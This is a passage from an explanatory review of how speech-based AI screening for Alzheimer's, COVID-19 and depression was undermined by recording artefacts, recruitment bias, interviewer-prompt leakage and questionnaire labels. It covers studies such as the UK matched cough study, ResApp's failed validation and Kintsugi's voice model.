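The paper also tested Spanish recordings from a clinic in Chile, in which people had marked the speech by hand. The AUC on the parts without speech reached 0.75. Sixteen of the 21 patients' recordings had a low sampling rate, compared with two of the 18 controls'. A rule that diagnosed Alzheimer's from the sampling rate alone would therefore be right for 32 of the 39 people. Converting every file to the lowest rate did not remove the problem, probably because the recording devices also differed in other ways. Evening out the loudness and then removing noise brought the AUC closer to chance.

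Even a chance score on silence would not prove that a dataset is sound, because a microphone can distort speech without affecting the pauses. Jouaiti and Ma also found that noise removal *raised* the F1 score on silence from 0.52 to 0.87 with one set of features, in smartphone recordings of 37 people, some with Parkinson's. The test set had only about seven people, so the size of the change means little, but the result does show that noise removal can't be relied on.

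Cleaning recordings can also make a model perform worse on other datasets. Sun and colleagues trained models on the original Pitt recordings and on the cleaned challenge datasets made from them, then tested the models on the Lu corpus, an independent set of Cookie Theft descriptions by 27 patients and 29 controls. Models trained on the cleaned datasets scored higher on held-back parts of the same data, but training on the original recordings gave the best result on Lu, an F1 score of 0.745 averaged over patients and controls. Cleaning both the training and the test recordings with the same software recovered only part of the lost performance.

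This result is hard to explain by the noise shortcut alone, because a model that had learned only the background sound of Pittsburgh in the 1980s should have failed on Lu. In Sun and colleagues' main experiment, models trained on the original and cleaned versions of the full corpus also scored similarly on their own test data, whereas Liu and colleagues found a 15-point gap. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues kept the main speech network fixed and trained only a small part on top, while Liu and colleagues retrained the network on the recordings, which gave it more freedom to learn the noise. So even if a dataset contains a shortcut, a model trained on it may not use it. But Lu has only 56 recordings, so differences of several points between models could be due to chance.

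### How microphones, distance and room noise change the measurements

Awan, Bensoussan and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of recording instrumentation on measurements of voice in sentence contexts*, measured the effect of equipment by using the same voices for every device. They played recordings of 24 people, 18 of whom had disordered voices, through the mouth of a dummy head. They recorded the playback with a laboratory microphone, two phones, two tablets and a cheap headset, first in a soundproof booth at 44 decibels and then with added noise from three clinic rooms, at about 55 to 59 decibels.

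One of their measures was cepstral peak prominence, which reflects how clearly the regular vibration of the voice stands out and falls when a voice is breathy or hoarse. It also fell when Awan and colleagues added room noise, and it was lower on the tablets' built-in microphones than on the laboratory microphone, so the same voice would seem hoarser on a tablet in a noisy clinic. But the ranking of the 24 voices changed little, with correlations of at least 0.90 between each device and the laboratory microphone. A study that records everyone the same way can therefore still compare their voices.

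Other measurements failed completely. When a tablet recorded the 24 voices from 45 centimetres with noise from one of the clinic rooms, one method of estimating pitch gave 15 of them a value near 450 hertz, the upper limit of its search range. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.058 with those from the laboratory microphone. A second method, which finds the delay at which a sound wave best matches a copy of itself, remained strongly correlated with the laboratory values, so the choice of analysis software can matter as much as the choice of device.

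Pauses are more relevant to dementia than hoarseness, but they are hard to measure consistently. Noffs, Cobler-Lichter and colleagues (2023), in *Plug-and-play microphones for recording speech and voice with smart devices*, recorded 18 people on several microphones at once. The reference microphone was 8 centimetres from the mouth, a clip-on was at 20 centimetres, and two others were on a table 50 centimetres away. Average pitch agreed to within 0.1 hertz, but the share of time spent pausing in the same speech could differ by 20 to 30% between microphones, and average pause length by more.

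The disagreement arises because the software treats any sound below a loudness threshold as silence, and sets that threshold relative to the loudest speech. In open air, moving a microphone from 8 to 50 centimetres away weakens the voice by about 16 decibels but leaves room noise unchanged. Speech and silence then differ less in loudness, so the software misclassifies more of each. A patient who sits back from the microphone could appear to pause more or less than a control who leans forward.

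### Using transcripts instead

A careful manual transcript leaves out background noise and contains the same words whichever microphone was used. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* therefore recommends using only transcripts or other hand-marked features for existing datasets with uneven recording conditions. Automatic transcription gives weaker protection because poor audio causes more errors. Transcripts also don't remove differences in age or education. The Pitt controls had more schooling than the patients, which could easily affect their vocabulary.

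In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models trained on transcripts or audio work on new data. They trained models on three of four English and Mandarin datasets and tested them on the fourth. With Pitt as the test set, a transcript model reached an AUC of 0.739, while two audio models scored 0.502 and 0.574. This is good evidence that the words people choose carry some sign of dementia. Age is unlikely to explain the result, because models given only information such as age and sex averaged 0.469 across the four tests.

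On NCMMSC, a Mandarin dataset that mixes picture descriptions with word-fluency tests and conversation, the transcript model scored only 0.520, with a 95% interval from 0.407 to 0.627. Adding a few simple measures, such as the proportion of pronouns, raised this to 0.615, but the interval for the improvement just includes zero.

The model's best score, 0.968 on the Mandarin Chou corpus, is probably the result of leakage, meaning that the model trained on some of the people it was tested on. The corpus's speakers came from Cardinal Tien Hospital in Taipei, according to TalkBank's *DementiaBank Mandarin Chou Corpus*, and Lu and colleagues count 261 recordings. One of their three training datasets was TAUKADIAL, a 2024 challenge on mild cognitive impairment, the stage between normal ageing and dementia. *Connected Speech-Based Cognitive Assessment in Chinese and English* (2024), which introduced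 TAUKADIAL, also reports 261 Chinese recordings and ethical approval from the same hospital. The overlap would also inflate the average of 0.769 that Lu and colleagues report for the four tests.

They also checked 70 individual measures of speech and language, and found that 59 were higher in patients in some datasets and lower in others. The share of silence, for example, was lower in patients than in controls in NCMMSC but higher in the other three. The count of 59 includes differences of any size. If the direction were random in each of four independent datasets, about 61 of the 70 measures would conflict, so most of them had no dependable direction. Pronouns were an exception, and made up a higher proportion of patients' speech in every dataset.

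A model can learn to predict a diagnosis from the language a person speaks, and using transcripts would not remove this shortcut. In the multilingual PREPARE collection, every Mandarin recording came from someone with mild cognitive impairment. *The Voice of Equity* (2026) reports that both of its models consequently labelled every Mandarin speaker as impaired.

A cheap speech test would be most useful for early detection, but results there are weaker. *Unveil Multi-Picture Descriptions for Multilingual Mild Cognitive Impairment Detection via Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that several earlier models did well in cross-validation on TAUKADIAL but scored below 60% on its separate test set. In the training data, 74 of 129 people had mild cognitive impairment, so answering "impaired" every time would score 57% there.

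Describing a picture may also be the wrong task for finding early memory loss, since the picture stays in view throughout. For *The PARLO Dementia Corpus*, Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026) recorded German speakers at nine memory clinics, including people with mild impairment due to Alzheimer's. Their first experiments suggest that speech is particularly informative when people have to recall something.

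## COVID-19 from a cough

When the COVID-19 pandemic began, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were already building a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech. In *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020) adapted it to coughs that people had recorded on their own phones and computers. They reported a sensitivity of 98.5%, a specificity of 94.2% and an AUC of 0.97 among people with an official test result, and a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83.2% among people without symptoms.

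The result for people without symptoms was the most exciting, because they can spread the virus without knowing it and have little reason to get tested. MIT's *Artificial intelligence model detects asymptomatic Covid-19 infections through cellphone-recorded coughs* describes plans for a free app that people would cough into every day before going to a classroom, factory or restaurant.

### Volunteers who already had a diagnosis

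In April and May 2020, volunteers recorded about three coughs each on the team's website and answered ten questions about themselves, their symptoms and any diagnosis. Laguarta and colleagues took everyone who reported having COVID-19, about 2,660 people, and picked an equal number at random from the rest. They trained the model on 4,256 people and tested it on the other 1,064.

The labels were the volunteers' own reports, based on an official test, a doctor's assessment or self-diagnosis. The team did not balance the two groups by age, sex or country, and argued that its volunteers resembled the people who would choose to use a screening tool. But these volunteers already knew, or thought they knew, whether they were infected, which people who use a screening tool don't. The team's rules for including a recording also required recent symptoms that the person still had when coughing. It is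 unclear how people without symptoms could meet that rule, so the 100% figure is hard to interpret.

The model's design is another reason for caution. It combined three neural networks, one of which the team had first trained to tell from a cough whether a person spoke English or Spanish. That network identified the language correctly 86% of the time, and it contributed more to detecting COVID-19 than the other two. Laguarta and colleagues believed it had learned about the lungs and airways. But a person's language is also a clue to their country, and in spring 2020 infection rates and access to tests varied greatly between countries. A baseline given only country and symptoms would have helped show how much of the score came from the cough.

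The paper's plan for testing people in groups was also too optimistic. A school would raise the alarm if at least three people in a class of 25 tested positive, and according to the paper, only 1% of uninfected classes would set off a false alarm. That rate requires the model to wrongly flag only about 2% of uninfected people. At the reported specificity of 94.2%, it would flag 5.8%. If errors are independent, about 17% of uninfected classes would then set off a false alarm. At the 83.2% specificity reported for people without symptoms, about 82% of uninfected classes would.

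### The papers that followed

Many other teams had the same idea. IEEE Spectrum's *AI Recognizes COVID-19 in the Sound of a Cough* mentions projects in Oklahoma, Mumbai, Lausanne and Cambridge. It suggests that the success of several models means infection always changes the sounds a person makes, even without noticeable symptoms. But teams that recruit people in similar ways can give their models the same shortcut, so the success of several models is weaker evidence than it seems.

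By July 2022, 93 papers had reported that audio could reveal COVID-19, according to *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024). Of these, 75 reported an AUC or F1 score above 0.75, and 44 above 0.90. Some of the datasets were tiny. A 2022 review, *Challenges and Opportunities of Deep Learning for Cough-Based COVID-19 Diagnosis*, lists a result of 97.4% on a dataset of 100 and says that too few researchers tested their models for bias.

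Early research gave reasons to doubt claims that AI could detect COVID-19 from a cough. *Artificial intelligence enabled preliminary diagnosis for COVID-19 from voice cues and questionnaires* (Shimon, Shafat and colleagues, 2021) reported an average accuracy of 80% using recordings of coughs and vowels, but 83% using six questions about symptoms. *A summary of the ComParE COVID-19 challenges*, which covers two public competitions, cites research in which models scored lower once researchers controlled for bias, and much lower when tested on a different dataset from the one used to train them.

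### How recruitment tied symptoms to infection

Coppock and colleagues ran a much larger study as part of the UK government's response to the pandemic. Between March 2021 and March 2022, they collected recordings from 67,842 adults who had taken a PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus. Of these, 23,514 had tested positive. Participants read a sentence aloud, breathed out sharply three times, coughed once, and then coughed three times in a row. The team fixed its analysis plan in advance, including who would go into each training and test set.

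The study recruited participants through REACT and Test and Trace. REACT was a survey that tested random samples of people in England to estimate how common the virus was. Test and Trace was the national testing service, which most people used because they had symptoms. Infected people who felt well rarely went to Test and Trace, so the study contained very few of them. REACT supplied a higher proportion of uninfected people, and most of the uninfected people in the study had no symptoms.

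This is recruitment bias, in which the way people enter a study changes how their traits are related. COVID-19 does cause symptoms, but the recruitment made infection and symptoms occur together more often than they do in the population. The table compares the study with an illustrative general population in which 2% of people are infected, and with a matched test set that the team built later. The last column gives the AUC of a rule that classifies everyone with any symptom as infected.

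| Group | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | Correlation of symptoms with infection | AUC of the "any symptom" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the study | 96% | 27% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Illustrative general population | 65% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Matched test set | 93% | 93% | 0 | 0.50 |

The difference between correlations of 0.66 and 0.15 exaggerates the bias, because a correlation also depends on how common infection is. If 35% of the illustrative population were infected, as in the study, its correlation would be about 0.45. The AUC doesn't depend on how common infection is, and its drop from 0.85 to 0.73 shows that the bias was still substantial.

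The team's best model was an audio spectrogram transformer, the same type of network that Shukla and colleagues used for Parkinson's. When Coppock and colleagues divided people into training and test sets at random, with nobody in both, its AUC on the spoken sentence was 0.846, about the same as the 0.85 for the "any symptom" rule. A model that detected only whether someone sounded ill could therefore have reached that AUC.

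Sounding ill is a real effect of COVID-19, but people already know whether they have a cough or a sore throat, so a recording is only useful if it adds something to what they can report. Colds and flu also make people sound ill. In Healthcare in Europe's *Can an AI predict Covid-19 from cough sounds?*, Kieran Baker, a member of the team, explains that the model used audible symptoms as a proxy for infection and so diagnosed COVID-19 too often.

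### Matching people by their symptoms

Coppock and colleagues used matching to remove the link between symptoms and infection. They grouped people who had the same recruitment route, sex, ten-year age band and answers about six items: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and whether they had any symptom. Within each group they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people. For example, if a group contained 40 infected women in their thirties with a cough and 10 uninfected ones, they would keep all 10 uninfected women and choose 10 of the 40 infected women at random.

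This left 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. In this set, age, sex and reported symptoms do not predict infection, so a model has to use something else. The AUC fell from 0.846 to 0.619 (95% interval 0.594 to 0.644).

To test whether the model had learned to rely on symptoms and ignored a better cue, Coppock and colleagues retrained it on matched people, so that symptoms were no help during training either. Its AUC on the matched test set rose only to 0.635. The matched training set was about a fifth the size of the unmatched one, so a larger set might have helped a little more, but there was no sign of a strong signal hidden by the symptoms.

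The team had also built two test sets that were meant to be difficult. In one, participants differed from those in the training data in characteristics such as location, ethnicity and first language. The other contained only people who joined after 29 November 2021, later than anyone in the training data. The table gives the transformer's AUC for each type of recording.

| Recording | Random split | New demographic groups | Later dates | Matched |
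|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.818 | 0.619 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.781 | 0.577 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.768 | 0.561 |
| Sharp breaths | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.725 | 0.581 |

Scores on the two difficult sets were only slightly lower than on the random split. The team had recruited these participants in the same two ways, so symptoms were still a strong clue to infection. When Coppock and colleagues matched the people who joined later, the AUC for the sentence fell from 0.818 to 0.621. Without that matching, the team could have reported that its model worked on new groups of people and held up over time.

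Coughs, which had prompted the initial excitement, did worse than the spoken sentence on every test set. After matching, the AUC for a single cough was 0.561, slightly above chance.

### Audio against a questionnaire

The matched result is a strict measure of the model's usefulness, because about 93% of the people in that test set had symptoms and the model mostly had to tell COVID-19 from other illnesses. A screening programme would also test many healthy people, who are easier to identify as uninfected.

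Coppock and colleagues therefore selected a sample of participants that resembled the general population. They assumed that 65% of infected people had symptoms and tried three different rates for uninfected people. They compared the audio model with a random forest that used people's reported symptoms and details such as age, sex and smoking. A third model used the same information plus the audio model's output.

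| Uninfected people with symptoms | AUC, audio | AUC, questionnaire | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The questionnaire did better than audio in all three cases. In the 20% case, audio did about as well as the "any symptom" rule, which needs one question and no recording.

Adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.787 in the 20% case. This gain is far too consistent to be chance, so the recordings contain information that the answers don't. That information need not be specific to COVID-19. For instance, the questionnaire recorded whether people had a cough, while a recording might also reveal how bad it was. Some people may also have left out a symptom that the model could detect from the audio.

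Differences between the recruitment routes could also contribute. REACT participants took their tests on roughly fixed dates, whereas people usually went to Test and Trace in the days after falling ill. The team set the mix of ages, sexes and symptoms in its imitation population, but does not describe balancing the recruitment routes.

Coppock and colleagues looked for such hidden differences in the matched test set. One check replaced each infected person's sound measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person. This should have removed any sound that only infected people make, leaving a simpler model with a score of 0.50. The model scored 0.55, down from 0.60 before the swap. The remaining 0.05 suggests that the two groups still differed in some other way, such as background noise. The team considers these checks inconclusive, so some of the score on the matched test set may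 still reflect a real effect of the virus on the voice.

Even a real gain in AUC may not improve a testing programme, because a programme has to pick one threshold. Coppock and colleagues measured the value of a test by the infections it prevents. Suppose that everyone with a positive result isolates, that each infected person would otherwise infect R others, and that isolating one person does as much harm as c infections. Leaving out any harm from false reassurance, the formula is

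benefit per test = prevalence × sensitivity × (R − c) − (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × c.

In the illustrative population, where prevalence is 2%, the "any symptom" rule has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%. If R is 1 and c is 0.02, the rule prevents the equivalent of about 9 infections per 1,000 people tested. If c is 0.2 instead, it does more harm than good because so many uninfected people have to isolate. When the team compared the questionnaire with and without audio, each version did better for some values of prevalence, R and c.

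The team also repeated the comparison on data from an independent project. In *Sounds of COVID-19*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2022) used recordings collected through a phone app to examine how biases and choices of method affect such tests. They had roughly balanced infected and uninfected people by age and sex, but 84% of the infected had symptoms, compared with 49% of the uninfected. On their test set, a symptom model trained by Coppock and colleagues had an AUC of 0.81, while two audio models, one designed by Han and colleagues, scored 0.68 and 0.66. The set had only 200 samples, but the symptom model's 95% interval (0.76 to 0.86) is entirely above both audio models' intervals.

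### ResApp's test and Pfizer's bid

ResApp Health, a listed Australian company, already had approval in Europe and Australia for an app that diagnoses respiratory diseases from coughs. It announced a COVID-19 version in *ResApp announces positive results for a new novel smartphone-based COVID-19 screening test* (March 2022). In a trial of 741 patients in the United States and India, 446 of them infected, the test had an AUC of 0.93. ResApp proposed a threshold with 92% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and pointed out that this sensitivity was higher than that of rapid antigen tests in real use.

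The scores came from cross-validation, not from a separate group of patients. ResApp described the test as based on cough audio, but the model also used patients' reported symptoms, so it is unclear how much the coughs contributed to the AUC of 0.93. Only 14 of the patients had no symptoms, although the company wanted to sell the test for screening employees, students and travellers, most of whom would feel well.

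ResApp checked whether the model was merely detecting respiratory illness by running it on pre-pandemic data from 1,007 patients with other respiratory conditions. It correctly classified more than 90% of them as not having COVID-19, and the company concluded that the model was identifying COVID-19 specifically. But these patients came from an earlier study, so the model may have distinguished them from the COVID-19 patients by differences in how the two studies made their recordings. That would also explain why it correctly classified a larger share of them than of the uninfected people in the new trial.

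In April 2022 the drug company Pfizer agreed to buy ResApp for A$0.115 a share, or about A$100 million. An independent expert valued the shares at more than that, and the companies renegotiated while ResApp was testing the model on new patients. Under the terms in *Increased Scheme Consideration from Pfizer* (2022), Pfizer would pay A$0.207 a share if the new results came close to the original ones and an independent statistician confirmed them. Otherwise it would pay A$0.146. The agreement defined "close" before the results were known, so ResApp could not choose a more flattering measure afterwards.

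| | First announcement | Minimum for the higher price | New patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 92% | 86% | 84% |
| Specificity | 80% | 71% | 58% |
| False alarms per 100 uninfected people | 20 | 29 | 42 |

The test missed both targets. ResApp's shares fell 28.6% on the day of the news, as Biotech Daily reported in *Resapp Fails Confirmation Target* (2022). In its annual report, published with *Appendix 4E* (2022), ResApp put the number of new patients at 1,566 and called the performance "not commercially viable".

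ResApp had recruited the new patients in the same two countries through the same research programme, so this was a fairly easy test. The report lists several possible causes: new variants of the virus, changes in the other illnesses of people who came for testing, and confounders and biases in the training data. The published figures aren't enough to tell which of these were responsible. ResApp said it was still confident that COVID-19 leaves a unique signature in a cough, but that it would need more patients to develop a usable test.

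The model still had some ability to detect infection, since it flagged 84% of infected people and only 42% of uninfected ones. The patients' reported symptoms could account for some or all of this. But the test would have done a poor job of reducing the need for other tests, which was its main selling point. If 2% of 1,000 people were infected, it would have sent about 428 for a second test to find 17 of the 20 infected. At the accuracy ResApp first announced, it would have sent about 214 and found 18.

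Pfizer still bought the company. In August it raised its offer to A$0.208 a share, slightly more than it had promised for a successful result. ResApp Health's *Scheme of Arrangement has been Implemented* (2022) confirms that the sale went through in September. ResApp also had other products, including a sleep apnoea app that US regulators had cleared in July, so the higher price is not evidence that the COVID-19 test worked.

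## Depression from interviews and short voice samples

Depression has no laboratory test like the one the UK's COVID-19 study could compare its model with. Doctors diagnose it by talking to the patient, often with a questionnaire, but researchers who train models on speech mostly use a questionnaire score alone as the label. They have reason to expect some signal in speech, because people in a depressive episode tend to speak more slowly and to pause longer and more often. Their choice of words may change too, so researchers have trained models on transcripts as well as on sound.

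### The DAIC-WOZ interviews

Much of the research on detecting depression from speech depends on one small dataset, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). In a 2026 preprint, *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies from a systematic review of this research, 20 of which used DAIC-WOZ.

The dataset contains interviews with 189 people, including US veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. Each participant talked to Ellie, an animated character on a screen. A hidden person in another room (the "Wizard of Oz") chose Ellie's lines from a list of 191, which ranged from "uh huh" to questions about sleep. The fixed list was supposed to make the interviews consistent.

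Participants also filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-question survey of recent depression symptoms, and their scores determined who was labeled depressed. The labels therefore reflect self-reported symptoms, not a clinician's diagnosis.

The organisers set aside 107 interviews for training, 35 for development (adjusting a model before its final test) and 47 for testing. They kept the test labels private for a competition, so many papers report results on the 35 development interviews. Only 12 of those 35 people were depressed, and each misclassified interview lowers accuracy by about three percentage points.

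### What a model can learn from the interviewer

Some teams gave their models Ellie's lines as well as the participants' answers, arguing that her questions provide useful context, and they generally reported higher scores. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ: On the Validity of Using the Therapist's Prompts*, suspected another explanation. They trained some models only on the participants' words and others only on Ellie's.

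They used two kinds of model: Longformer, a language model that can read long texts, and a graph network, which links interviews through the words they contain and ignores word order. They scored both with F1, which for the depressed group is

F1 = (2 × precision × sensitivity) / (precision + sensitivity).

The F1 score for depression is high only if the model finds most of the depressed people and is usually right when it flags someone. Burdisso and colleagues calculated F1 for the depressed group and for the controls, then averaged the two. On the 35 interviews, a model that called everyone healthy would be right 66% of the time, but its average F1 would be only about 0.40.

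The last column of the table is worked out from the F1 scores.

| Text used | F1, Longformer | F1, graph network | Correct answers, graph network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's words | 0.72 | 0.85 | 30 of 35 |
| Ellie's lines | 0.84 | 0.88 | 31 of 35 |
| Both, flagging only if the two models agree | 0.79 | 0.90 | 32 of 35 |

The bottom row shows a deliberate attempt to exploit Ellie's lines. A person is counted as depressed only if the model trained on the participant's words and the model trained on Ellie's both flag them. The resulting 0.90 was the highest score anyone had reported on this dataset using text alone. The graph network's three scores differ by only one interview each, so they don't show that Ellie's lines are *more* informative than the participants' words. But it is remarkable that a model can do this well without any of the participant's words.

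The graph network also estimates how strongly each word indicates depression, so Burdisso and colleagues could see which parts of the interviews it relied on. These words were spread throughout the participants' speech, but in Ellie's they were concentrated in a stretch after the halfway point, when the conversation turns to past mental health problems. A Longformer trained on the second half of Ellie's lines scored 0.84, the same as one trained on all of them, while one trained on the first half scored 0.60.

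The operator could ask anyone whether they had ever been diagnosed with depression, but would ask the follow-up questions only if the answer was yes, so the follow-up questions reveal the answer. In one interview, the model relied on just four of Ellie's questions and ignored everything else she said, including the question about the diagnosis.

This is leakage if the model is supposed to find depression that nobody has yet asked about. An interviewer who has just heard about a diagnosis doesn't need a model to detect it. A model that depends on follow-up questions would also tend to miss people whose depression is new, who need screening most.

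Removing Ellie's lines may not remove all the leakage, because participants also talk about their diagnoses and therapy in their answers. The evidence was spread across their speech, which suggests that the model did not depend mainly on such answers, but Burdisso and colleagues did not test a version with them removed.

### Two more sets of interviews

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues repeated the comparison on two more datasets. E-DAIC uses the same kind of interview as DAIC-WOZ, but software controls Ellie. ANDROIDS contains interviews with 116 Italians, 64 of them depressed. Clinicians assigned its labels using standard diagnostic criteria, and its controls match the patients in age, gender and education.

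These are the F1 scores on the development data, or in cross-validation for ANDROIDS.

| Model and text used | ANDROIDS | DAIC-WOZ | E-DAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, participant | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Longformer, interviewer | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Graph network, participant | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Graph network, interviewer | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.74 |

The ANDROIDS interviewers were told to say as little as possible, yet a model given only their words scored 0.98. The graph network relied on questions about family, work and the past week. It is unclear why these questions would differ so much between patients and controls.

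Transcription errors could be part of the reason. Neither ANDROIDS nor E-DAIC came with transcripts of the interviewer, so Watawana and colleagues produced them with speech recognition software. In one E-DAIC excerpt, the interviewer's side includes "Thanks for watching!", which is almost certainly a software error. If such errors depend on background sound, even a text-only model could pick up differences in recording conditions, like those in the Pitt corpus. Watawana and colleagues acknowledge that transcription errors may have affected their comparison.

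They also had the labels for the 47 DAIC-WOZ test interviews, where scores were much lower. The graph network's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.59 when it used the participants' words and from 0.88 to 0.62 when it used Ellie's. One likely reason is that Watawana and colleagues had tried several settings and kept whichever did best on the development interviews, the same practice that made random numbers appear to detect Parkinson's.

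Longformer scored 0.68 on the test interviews with the participants' words and 0.53 with Ellie's. On the E-DAIC test set, it scored higher with Ellie's words (0.56) than with the participants' (0.40). The shortcut is therefore less dependable than we would expect from the 0.90. The participants' words still gave some information about depression in DAIC-WOZ, but scores of 0.59 to 0.68 are modest when random guessing would score just under 0.5.

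The score of 0.93 from participants' words in ANDROIDS is more encouraging because the labels are better and age and education can't explain it. But people with a clinical diagnosis may mention their illness or treatment, and the score comes from cross-validation within a single dataset.

### Kintsugi's study

Kintsugi, a Californian startup, tried to detect depression from how people speak, regardless of what they say. Its main study, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025), was far larger than those on DAIC-WOZ and had no interviewer. The researchers recruited adults in the United States and Canada through social media and paid them $5 each. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and owned a stake in it.

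Participants filled in the PHQ-9, which adds a ninth question to the PHQ-8, and spoke for at least 25 seconds on their own device in answer to "How was your day?" PHQ-9 scores range from 0 to 27, and the study counted 10 or more as moderate to severe depression. The team trained its model on 10,442 people and tested it on 4,456 others.

The model could give three results: signs of depression detected, not detected, or "further evaluation recommended" when its score was in between. The published accuracy figures exclude the 920 people with in-between scores, about a fifth of the test set. For the other 3,536, sensitivity was 71.3% (95% interval 69.0 to 73.5) and specificity was 73.5% (71.5 to 75.5).

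The model was more likely to flag women than men, and younger people than older people. Depression is also more common among women and the young, so the model might have been recognising sex and age from the voice rather than depression. The study did not report a baseline that used only age and sex, but its results for separate groups allow a rough check. The last column gives Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), which is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

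| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 71.3% | 73.5% | 0.45 |
| Women | 74.0% | 68.9% | 0.43 |
| Men | 59.3% | 83.9% | 0.43 |
| Under 60 | 71.9% | 71.8% | 0.44 |
| 60 and over | 63.4% | 86.8% | 0.50 |

Sex explains little of the result, because J hardly changes when it is calculated within each sex. It would be close to zero if the model had mostly been telling men from women. Age probably doesn't explain much either, although "under 60" is a wide band. This is some of the better evidence that a short voice sample carries information about depression. The model still missed about four in ten of the depressed men to whom it gave a definite result.

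The study recruited its training and test participants through the same advertisements during the same period, so it was not an external validation. Of the 21,472 people who met the other entry criteria, the team dropped 6,574, or 31%, because their audio was unusable. A service that relies on people's own phones could have similar losses.

More than 45% of the participants scored as depressed, far more than in the general population. Of the people the model flagged, 69% had a high questionnaire score, but that share would be much lower in ordinary screening. If 100 of 1,000 people screened were depressed, then at the published rates the model would flag about 71 of them and 239 of the other 900, so only 23% of those flagged would be depressed.

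That calculation assumes everyone gets a definite result. If a fifth of each group got an indeterminate result, as in the study's test set overall, the model would flag about 57 depressed people and 189 others, and refer about 206 more for further evaluation. About 450 of the 1,000 people would then need a follow-up.

### Questionnaires as labels

"Depressed" in these calculations means a score of at least 10 on the PHQ-9. Mazur and colleagues put the questionnaire's sensitivity and specificity at 88% each. If a clinician would diagnose 100 people in a group of 1,000, then 88 of those 100 would score at least 10, but so would 108 of the other 900, and more than half of the "depressed" labels would be wrong.

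These errors affect the model's accuracy too. Suppose that its chance of flagging someone depends only on whether their questionnaire score is high or low. Its sensitivity for a clinician's diagnosis would then be

0.88 × 71.3% + 0.12 × 26.5% ≈ 66%,

and the same reasoning gives a specificity of about 68%. The true figures could be better if the voice reveals depression that the questionnaire misses, but a study that uses only the questionnaire can't show this.

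The errors may not be random, either. Burdisso and colleagues point out that people's answers can depend on their mood that day, their other illnesses and their relationship with the clinician, and that some people exaggerate their symptoms. If men tend to understate theirs, a model trained on their answers will learn to classify depressed men as healthy. Kintsugi trained its network on PHQ-9 scores (*Mazur Supplemental Materials*, 2025). The company argued that its model could provide a more objective signal than questionnaires (Hart, *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, The Verge, 2026), but agreement with a questionnaire is weak support for that argument.

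Kintsugi planned a study with a better label, a structured interview by a clinician. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pivotal Study* describes a trial that would compare the model with this interview in up to 1,000 US adults. Interviews are imperfect too. Founder Grace Chang's slides for a public hearing, *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, give an agreement of 0.28 for the clinician interview, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chang used this figure to argue that regulators should not expect near-perfect accuracy from a model. But if clinicians really agree that little, establishing any model's accuracy is also hard.

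### Why Kintsugi closed

Kintsugi announced in early 2026 that it was closing and would release most of its technology for free. It had been seeking clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through the De Novo route, which is for low-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. Accounts differ on how far it got.

- In the closure announcement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang wrote that the company had "navigated the rigorous path" of De Novo clearance and blamed a "distressed market". She did not mention a rejection.
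- Hart reported that Kintsugi ran out of money while waiting for its "final submission", that federal government shutdowns had slowed the process, and that attempts to raise more money had failed.
- The consultancy Innolitics, in *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market Without Burning Your Runway* (2026), stated that Kintsugi never got to file its De Novo application. Innolitics sells regulatory advice, and the article admits to having no inside knowledge.
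- In the startup newsletter Failory, Nico's *4 Years in Limbo* reported Chang as saying that the company had spent over $16 million on the process and needed another $1 million to $4 million to finish.

Chang's slides help reconcile these accounts. They list four one-hour meetings with the FDA between 2022 and 2025, all "pre-subs", meaning discussions before a formal application. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting Announcement* (2025) dates the hearing to 6 November 2025, a few months before the closure. But the slides also refer to a "De Novo submission", which could mean a partial filing or one in preparation.

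Kintsugi most likely ran out of money before the FDA had a complete application to judge. None of these accounts reports a rejection, so the closure is not evidence that the model failed, but the model did not pass FDA review either. Chang's slides describe it as validated against clinicians' interviews in the trial but don't give its sensitivity or specificity, and the trial registry still lists the study as enrolling.

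### Tests by outsiders

The model that Kintsugi released is newer than the one in the 2025 study. Kintsugi reports in *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* that it developed the model with 863 hours of speech from about 35,000 people. The model is built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Kintsugi says it uses only the sound of speech and not the words, but Whisper is designed to turn speech into words, so some information about the words could still affect the result.

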